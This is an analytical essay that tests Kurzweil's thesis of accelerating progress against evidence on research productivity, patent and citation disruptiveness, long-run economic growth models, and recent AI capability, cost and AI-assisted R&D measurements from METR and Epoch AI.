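Chips partly fit Kurzweil's account. Better chips helped engineers design better ones, but not quite enough to sustain the pace without more engineers. Moore's law kept its steady pace because research effort grew by nearly 7% a year. Kurzweil also expects success to attract money, and in chips it did, but the extra money only kept the growth rate from falling. To double that rate, research effort would have had to grow by about 14% a year.

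### Doubts about the measurements

Nobody knows exactly how much research went into Moore's law, because firms such as Intel also work on things other than shrinking transistors. When Bloom and his colleagues counted only the semiconductor share of each firm's research, estimated from its patents, they found that effort had risen 8-fold rather than 18-fold. A broader count gave 26-fold. These figures put φ between about 0.78 and 0.86, so the choice of count makes little difference.

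Counting Intel alone, the rise is 347-fold. A post on the blog Nintil suggests that some companies may be getting worse at finding ideas, even if ideas are no harder to find. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so much of its increase must reflect its growing share of the industry's work.

Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, in which case twice as many of them would produce less than twice as many ideas. Bloom and his colleagues note that research productivity still falls even if you halve the growth rate of research effort to allow for this. For the whole economy, this adjustment would raise φ to about −0.7. Help from other fields can't explain the decline either, because a discovery in materials science that improved chips would make chip research look more productive.

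In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2017 version of the study, the writer raises a more basic objection by asking why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and his colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The choice of measure matters for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity, measured as the transistors each researcher adds per chip each year, rose about 160,000-fold.

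Across the whole economy, research productivity fell even when measured by absolute gains instead of percentage growth. Total factor productivity grew 1.7% a year, rising about 3.5-fold overall, and its yearly absolute gain roughly doubled. But research effort rose 23-fold, so the gain per researcher fell to about a twelfth of its original level. Percentage growth is the right test of Kurzweil's thesis anyway, because he forecasts growth that is at least exponential.

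### Growth without patents, or patents without growth

Total factor productivity is a poor measure of ideas because regulation, competition and many other things also affect it. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore asked separately whether research still produces ideas, measured by patents, and whether those ideas still produce growth. They matched patents to Census records of private US employers from 1977 to 2021, a much larger group than the publicly traded companies studied in most earlier work.

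One study found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. The ratio fell among publicly traded companies alone, which helps explain why earlier studies found a decline. Those companies' share of patents dropped from 63% to 55% as more invention moved to other firms.

Over time, increases in firms' research spending were also followed by larger increases in patents. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% went on to obtain about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was about 4.6%. This doesn't prove that the spending caused the patents, because a firm with a promising idea may both spend more and patent more. But that could explain the rise only if this effect had grown stronger over time.

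Firms may have become more willing to patent trivial inventions. Fort and colleagues checked this by looking at patents that other firms often cited, and at "breakthrough" patents, which are worded unlike earlier patents but like later ones. Firms also produced more of both kinds per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start. Breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell sharply and began to recover, much as you would expect from a new field going through an S-curve.

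Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship didn't weaken over four decades. Growth that patents didn't account for declined, especially after 2002. An essay in the magazine Asterisk takes a similar view, that ideas may have become harder to sell but no harder to find.

This is good evidence that American firms haven't run out of inventions. It is weaker evidence for accelerating returns, because Fort and her colleagues measure new patents per dollar, whereas Bloom and his colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. If φ were 1, patents per dollar would rise in proportion to the stock of existing ideas. If that stock tripled while patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, φ would be about 0.4. That value would contradict the economy-wide estimate of −2 but still fall well short of what Kurzweil's forecasts require.

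Ideas could still be part of the reason for the missing growth. Fort and her colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's inventions. Each firm's own research could then look as productive as ever while the economy as a whole got less from it.

Economists Ekerdt and Wu attribute the slowdown in science to a temporary cause. As research expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it, and this drag ends when the expansion does. According to Ritter's *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (2026), the White House science office appears to blame problems at funding agencies and universities, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make. Better institutions could reverse the first problem but only partly offset the second.

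### Counting breakthroughs

Other researchers have tried to count innovations directly. In 2005, the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 important events from a published history of science and technology, divided them by world population, and concluded that innovation per head had peaked in 1873. The futurist John Smart replied that much modern innovation happens inside machines and software, where the compilers of such histories don't see it. Kurzweil called the list arbitrary, though critics say the same of his own milestones. Dividing by population is also a problem because Kurzweil's claim is about total progress. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the number of innovations a year could have quadrupled while innovation per head fell. Most of those people also never had a chance to do research.

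A newer approach uses citations. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, studied 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that later researchers cite a paper without the work it built on if it makes that work obsolete, but tend to cite both if it extends that work.

Their measure, the CD index, sorts the papers that appear in the five years after a given paper into three groups:

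- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The index is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's disruption score, called the CD index, runs from −1 if the paper only consolidates earlier work to 1 if it completely displaces that work. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Two papers that led to Nobel prizes have very different scores. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced earlier models, scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which used established theorems to calculate the arrangement of electrons, scores −0.22.

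Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average score for patents fell from 0.30 to 0.06 in computing and communications and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine. Most of the decline came early, and the patent scores began to level off after 2000. In titles, verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to "improve" and "enhance".

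Park and colleagues also found that the *number* of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant, because total output grew so much. Kurzweil could therefore argue that breakthroughs are as frequent as before but harder to spot among the many lesser papers. But a constant number of breakthroughs a year is linear progress. If the rate had doubled every decade, the annual number would have grown about ninetyfold between 1945 and 2010.

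### The missing references

The index has a weakness that could produce a decline by itself. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so B and R are both zero. A single citation then gives the paper the maximum score of 1.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this perfect score in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the charts of the score distribution, but they still counted towards the averages. Removing them almost eliminated the decline in disruptiveness for papers and substantially reduced it for patents.

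Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents for a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that had perfect scores and no recorded references. The papers came from SciSciNet, a free alternative to the Web of Science database that Park and his colleagues had mainly used. Of these documents, 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did contain references. Database entries without recorded references had also become less common over time, so Holst and colleagues concluded that the fall in scores mostly reflected improvements in the databases.

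In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the critics' data were the bigger problem. About 20% of the works they could match in SciSciNet were not research. They included editorials, obituaries and children's books such as *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, which have no references. Of the critics' 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references of 45.

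Park and his colleagues also ran the critics' statistical model on the original data. The model separates out works with no references. Scores still fell, by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. They call this a large decline because the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one is about 0.09.

The comparison is fair, but the original decline was far larger. Paper scores had dropped by 0.36 and 0.48 in the fields at either end of the range, so only about a fifth of the fall remains for papers, compared with roughly half for patents. The model also adjusts for changes in citation habits, so missing references may not account for all of the difference. Both sides can be partly right, because scores did fall, but for papers they fell by much less than the headline figures of 92% to 100%.

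Citation habits may explain some of the remaining decline. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) point out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the index tends to fall as the volume of research grows. Papers now list more references, which makes a later paper more likely to cite at least one of them. Park and his colleagues had tried several corrections for this and still found a decline. Petersen's team later reanalysed the data and, according to The Economist, claimed that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. However, most of the original decline came before 2005.

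Even the claim that the number of breakthrough patents has stayed constant is disputed. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology. This rise would fit the faster improvement of information technologies better than a general slowdown does.

The original authors and two colleagues have since collected 105 studies of the question in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026), and report that the large majority found a decline. Many of these studies use the same index, or a similar one, and overlapping databases, so they can share errors. The studies that don't rely on citations are more informative. One, based on the text of US patents, found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.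 Others found declines when they looked at car models, mobile phones and recorded music.

The exceptions tend to come from young or fast-changing fields. For example, AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and highly disruptive patents recovered after 2008. Phone makers' most disruptive products were usually their first. This fits Kurzweil's S-curves, but the overall trend suggests that new bursts have not been frequent enough to make up for older fields maturing.

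*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026. The critics had softened their title to say that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led their research, nevertheless told his university, VUB, that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected. He added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. Park told his institution, INSEAD, that the decline is "still there and it is large".

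Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because Web of Science is not openly available. The critics say they reconstructed the original data, and Funk says they did it improperly. Curry and Waltman (2026) argue in *Disruption eruption* that the dispute is a reason for such research to use open data. By late October, the two sides had not reached a compromise, though Curry (2026) reported in *Meta Morsels 3* signs that one was possible.

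## Economic growth over centuries and in recent decades

Estimates of population and economic output go back thousands of years, while records of patents and papers cover decades, so the estimates allow a longer test of whether growth rates keep rising.

### The forecast that expired in November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

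N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth is almost exactly hyperbolic. Each doubling takes about half the time left before 2026.87, when the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite population.

Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, then

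dN/dt = c·N²

where c is a constant, and the solution is a hyperbola.

The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that the formula's date had a margin of five and a half years either way. On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The UN projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) has population growing by 0.83% in 2026, so the forecast won't come true within that margin either.

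| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual, approximately (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17–0.30 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The forecast looked accurate for more than thirty years, and in 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a piece called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. But the mechanism behind the forecast had already failed by then. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, and by the mid-1970s it was below the rate the formula required. Total population took another twenty years to fall below the forecast because it had started above it. Population doubled from 2 to 4 billion between about 1925 and 1975. The next doubling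 should have taken 26 years according to the formula, but it took about 47.

The formula failed because people began having fewer children. For most of history, better technology meant more food and more surviving children. But as countries grew richer, parents spent more on each child and had fewer. Annual births fell from 3.78 per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026).

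Income can't be the whole explanation for falling fertility, though. In an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick say that most of the recent fall has been in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They think world fertility is now probably too low to keep the population steady. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they project population will peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN expects.

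### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a better foundation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Following Thomas Malthus, he assumed that before modern times population grew until income per head fell back to subsistence, so technology determined how many people the land could feed. He also assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can use. A larger population therefore improves technology faster, and better technology supports a larger population.

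The loop can be very strong. If a third of farm output is due to land and the rest to labour, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. In the general growth equation, research effort then rises with the cube of technology (ε is 3), so growth speeds up as long as φ is above −2. Growth could therefore have accelerated throughout history even if ideas were getting much harder to find.

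Once extra income no longer increases population, ε falls to about zero, and φ has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. The estimate for the US economy, −2, is far below that. Kremer accounted for this change in a version of his model where population growth falls at high incomes. The loop could restart if something other than people, possibly AI, did the research.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When sea levels rose at the end of the last ice age, they cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them, and they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming and cities, and then Australia, whose people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania had simpler tools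 than Australia, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. There are only five cases, though, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

Kremer found that, over about a million years, world population grew faster when it was larger. Adding UN figures up to 2023 weakens this association, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The new figures cover a tiny part of the period, but they strongly affect the result because they include the largest populations on record.

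### A smooth curve or a few jumps

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of ordinary exponential growth instead of a single curve. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The last figure is how fast output would double if industry were the whole economy. The actual world economy, which also includes older activities, has never grown that fast.

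In Hanson's account, the growth rate stays constant for very long periods and then jumps more than a hundredfold. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every week or two. He thought the pattern weakly suggested that this could happen within a century. The evidence is weak because two jumps are too few to reliably estimate the timing or size of a third. If Hanson is right, Kurzweil's smooth extrapolation is also the wrong method, because the growth of a farming economy would not have revealed when industry was coming.

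*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which David Roodman wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, adds random shocks to the hyperbolic model of economic growth. In its model of world output since 10,000 BC, growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, but the shocks constantly push it up or down. They have lasting effects because a century of unusually high growth leaves a bigger economy, which then grows faster. Running the fitted model forward many times gives a range of dates at which output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047.

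That is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but Roodman didn't offer it as a forecast. He took the infinity as a sign that the economic system may be unstable, and showed that output could collapse instead if growth used up natural resources. Recent growth has also been slower than his model predicts. World output grew by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has averaged 3% to 3.5% since, even though the economy is now several times larger.

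In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the record shows hyperbolic growth, arguing that the ancient data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before modern times. Population estimates for the year 1 differ by almost a factor of two, and many of the earlier ones are little more than guesses. Output figures for early periods don't provide a separate check, because researchers mostly calculate them by multiplying population by an assumed income near subsistence.

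Kremer's main source for the past twelve thousand years, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), implies that population grew by about 0.12% a year between 1000 BC and 1 AD, but by only 0.04% a year over the next thousand years. On von Foerster's curve the rate should have risen by about two thirds, so either the acceleration was far from steady or the numbers are wrong. Growth picked up after 1000, to 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.18% between 1500 and 1700.

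Garfinkel's alternative is that growth was slow and roughly constant for thousands of years, then rose sharply once, with the Industrial Revolution. A hyperbola would still fit that pattern well, since it is almost flat for most of its length and then steep. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* gives this view some support. He refitted population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, with population doubling about every 2,000 years, then gradually sped up and became hyperbolic only from around 1700. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, by the economist Naudé (2026), puts the start of the Industrial Revolution at about the same date, though its method assumes that exactly six difficult steps led up to it.

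A single break doesn't perfectly fit the gradual acceleration that Yakovenko found before 1700 either. But if most of the acceleration came from one transition, history provides much less evidence that growth will accelerate again. Hyperbolic growth implies that a larger economy will grow faster for the same reason as before, whereas a break has its own causes, such as coal or new institutions, and may never happen again.

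### Two per cent a year

Economists who want to know how fast new technology raises living standards look at the richest countries, because poorer ones can grow much faster for a while by adopting existing methods, as China did. Income per head hardly grew in the centuries before 1800. In the United States, it has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the car, the computer and the internet. This growth is exponential, but its rate has stayed near 2%, without the second acceleration that Kurzweil's argument requires.

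Robert Gordon thinks growth at even this pace is over. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that a group of late nineteenth-century inventions, including electric light, running water, the combustion engine and the telephone, made changes to daily life that can happen only once, such as the replacement of horses by motor vehicles. By his figures, US total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet raised the rate to 1.0% for a decade, after which it fell to 0.4%.

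This record is strong evidence against steadily rising growth. Gordon's forecast is less well supported, because he bases his claim that future inventions will matter less on the inventions he can already see. He expected US output per hour to grow by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. It grew by a little over 2% a year from 2023 to 2025, which was still slower than during the internet boom.

In most growth models, a new idea raises productivity by some percentage. In *Additive Growth* (2022), however, Thomas Philippon found that total factor productivity in the United States since the Second World War, and in 22 other countries, fits a straight line better than an exponential. Productivity rises by about the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as the total grows. If he is right, economists did not need to look for a special cause of the productivity slowdown.

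The table compares three paths that all begin at 1 and grow by about 2% in the first year.

| Years from now | Constant amount each year | Constant 2% a year | Rate doubles every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 14 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 73 |

After 25 years the exponential and additive paths are only about 10% apart, so economists could easily mistake one for the other. After a century the exponential path is more than twice as high as the additive path, which by then is growing by only 0.7% a year. Income per head would grow faster than productivity, since more productive economies also build up more capital. With a typical capital share of one third, the additive path's threefold rise in productivity would raise income per head about fivefold, while the exponential path would raise it nearly twentyfold.

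Over longer periods, Philippon's line steepens at several points. The yearly addition to productivity rose in Britain in the seventeenth century and again around 1830, and in the United States around 1930, after electrification. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can come close to an exponential. Kurzweil could interpret these breaks as the arrival of new paradigms, but they are about a century or more apart, and the computer hasn't produced one.

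### Nordhaus's tests

A flat growth rate doesn't rule out a future singularity, because the forces that would cause one may still be building up. William Nordhaus, who compiled the long record of computing costs, looked for such forces in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. He defined a singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year, and considered two ways the economy could reach it.

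On the demand side, people could shift their spending towards information goods as these get cheaper, until the fastest-improving part of the economy makes up nearly all of it. Whether they do depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily buyers replace one kind of good with another:

spending on information / spending on everything else = a constant × (relative price of information)^(1 − σ)

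If σ, the elasticity of substitution between information and other goods, is 0.5, halving the price of information cuts the ratio of information spending to other spending by 29%. People use more information, but not enough to make up for the lower price, and sectors with slow productivity growth, such as housing and health care, take a growing share of spending. If σ is 1.25, each halving raises the ratio by 19%. At that rate, information would go from 5% of spending to half after 17 halvings, or 34 years if prices halved every two years. Nordhaus found that σ is probably below 1, so cheaper computing by itself probably makes computing a smaller part of the economy.

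On the supply side, if machines can replace workers easily enough, the economy can grow by building more machines, without needing more workers. Capital's share of income should then rise towards 100%, and productivity and wages should grow faster and faster.

Nordhaus applied seven tests for an approaching singularity, and the data passed two. Capital's share of income had risen, and information technology made up a growing part of the capital stock. Both trends were so slow that extrapolating them put the singularity about a century or more away. In the revised version, published in 2021, he again concluded that the singularity is not near.

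The boom in AI hardware since then has probably strengthened the second of these results, though spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 was only about 0.2% of world output. The tests also give little warning of sudden changes, because they extend past trends. If a new technology suddenly made machines much better substitutes for people, σ itself would change, and the earlier data would show little sign of it.

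### What the statistics miss

Kurzweil objects that output figures undercount the kind of progress he describes. Statisticians count a phone at roughly its price, though its computing power would have cost millions of dollars a few decades ago, and they count a free online encyclopedia as almost nothing. They do adjust for quality, but imperfectly.

The missing value can be large. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various online services for a year. The median answer was about $17,500 for search engines and $8,400 for email, both of which most people use for free.

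In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson tested whether unmeasured digital gains could explain the slowdown. He calculated that US output in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or about $8,400 a person, without the slowdown that began in 2004. People say they would want twice that amount per person to give up search engines alone, but they would also want a very large sum to give up running water, which has never counted for much in output either. And people already had email and search engines before 2004, so much of their value came too early to account for the missing output. Syverson also found that productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and that it slowed at least as much in those that made or used little information technology. If unmeasured digital gains were the cause, the slowdown should have been larger where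 there was more digital technology.

Mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if statisticians miss more growth now than they used to. Nordhaus showed in the 1990s that ordinary price statistics had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of about a thousand, because they tracked the prices of candles, oil and electricity rather than the price of the light people got from them. Gordon makes a similar point about clean water and the fall in infant deaths, which improved people's lives more than they raised measured output. Correcting the figures for all periods would therefore raise past growth too.

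Estimates suggest that the gap between true and measured growth has changed little. In *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2019) found that US statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013 because they handle new products badly, and that the shortfall rose only slightly after 2005. If true growth had doubled from 2% to 4% a year while the official rate stayed at 2%, the statistics would now be missing two percentage points a year. AI services could widen the gap, since many people use them for free. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that in 2024 Americans got about $97 billion of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, or about 0.3% of US output.

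## Whether progress in AI is accelerating

AI is the best evidence for Kurzweil's thesis. Although it has added little to measured economic growth so far, AI systems are improving very fast and already do part of the research that improves them.

Recent results in mathematics show the level AI systems have reached. On 2 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, a well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions) must map some smaller part of the space into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude's paper constructs an operator that doesn't,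 and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. In November, AI had also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers.

These proofs don't show whether progress is speeding up. Researchers can only tell that by measuring many models in the same way over several years.

### The length of task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, rates them by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks they can do. It introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Professionals with about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

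chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the system's time horizon. It measures difficulty, not how long the system works, and AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

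| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 17 hours | too long to measure reliably |

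METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and found the same pace for the whole period, which means 3.6-fold growth a year. But the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 (7-fold a year) and 89 days for those released since 2024 (17-fold a year). The data site Globaia, using METR's figures up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023.

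The trend has therefore steepened, though some of the change comes from the new set of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set gave GPT-4 a lower score and GPT-5 a higher one, which steepened the line between them. Epoch AI also analysed METR's figures and found that growth sped up by 40% around October 2024. This doesn't mean the rate keeps rising, and when METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an ordinary exponential, which has a constant growth rate, fitted much better than a hyperbola.

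People who follow the field closely have underestimated recent progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she judged her forecast much too conservative.

METR can't easily tell whether growth is still speeding up, because the best models now complete most of its tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR has timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the other 26 take.

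In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses them to assess the latest models. Exponential growth continued on tasks whose results a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse when a task called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

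Everyday work is harder for AI than METR's self-contained tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

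If the gap stayed at 40-fold, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by less than two years, since 40-fold growth is 5.3 doublings of 129 days each. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October.

### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks into a single score, so Epoch AI can still compare models after the best ones have mastered any one test. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

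By Globaia's figures, the index rose 8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 in the next 14 months to GPT-5, and 24 in the 15 months to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 6, 18 and 19 points a year. Epoch AI estimates a smaller change, with growth 90% faster from April 2024. The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by a steady 14 points a year after the first of these models appeared in September 2024.

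The index also shows a clear speed-up in 2024 but little acceleration since. Even the speed-up depends on the index's scale. The straight line would represent accelerating progress if points are harder to gain at 170 than at 130, and slowing progress if they are easier.

### Cheaper answers and their causes

The price of a given level of performance is easier to interpret. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or halves about every three months. In January 2025, a model that could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, the cost was 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

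The rate at which the price falls depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. A steady 13-fold fall each year would be ordinary exponential progress, though much faster than any fall in the price of computing. The falling prices are for results that AI has already achieved, while companies pay more and more to reach new ones.

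The extra spending is a large part of the explanation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Better chips contribute less, since AI chips' performance per dollar has been growing by about 49% a year. But their peak speed understates the gain, because memory and the links between chips have improved too. Over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

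The third cause is better methods, which let a model reach the same performance with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year.

Multiplying Anthropic's growth in spending by these gains from chips and methods gives total growth of about 17-fold a year. Measured in doublings, spending accounts for about half, methods for a little over a third and chips for about a seventh. These shares are rough because the figures come from different periods. Chips account for only about 1.5-fold of the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given score, leaving almost 9-fold for better methods, smaller models and lower profit margins.

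Spending can't keep quadrupling every year for long. Anthropic now spends at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, and three more years of such growth would take that to about $2.6 trillion, or roughly 2% of world output. If spending growth slows before then, AI progress can keep its pace only if methods or chips improve faster.

### AI that works on AI

Methods could improve faster if AI took over the research. Anthropic divides the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rates how much of each Claude does. According to figures that Globaia reproduces, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, with a person approving the results. None of the work was fully automated.

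METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

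The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which would make its progress look faster than the field's. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

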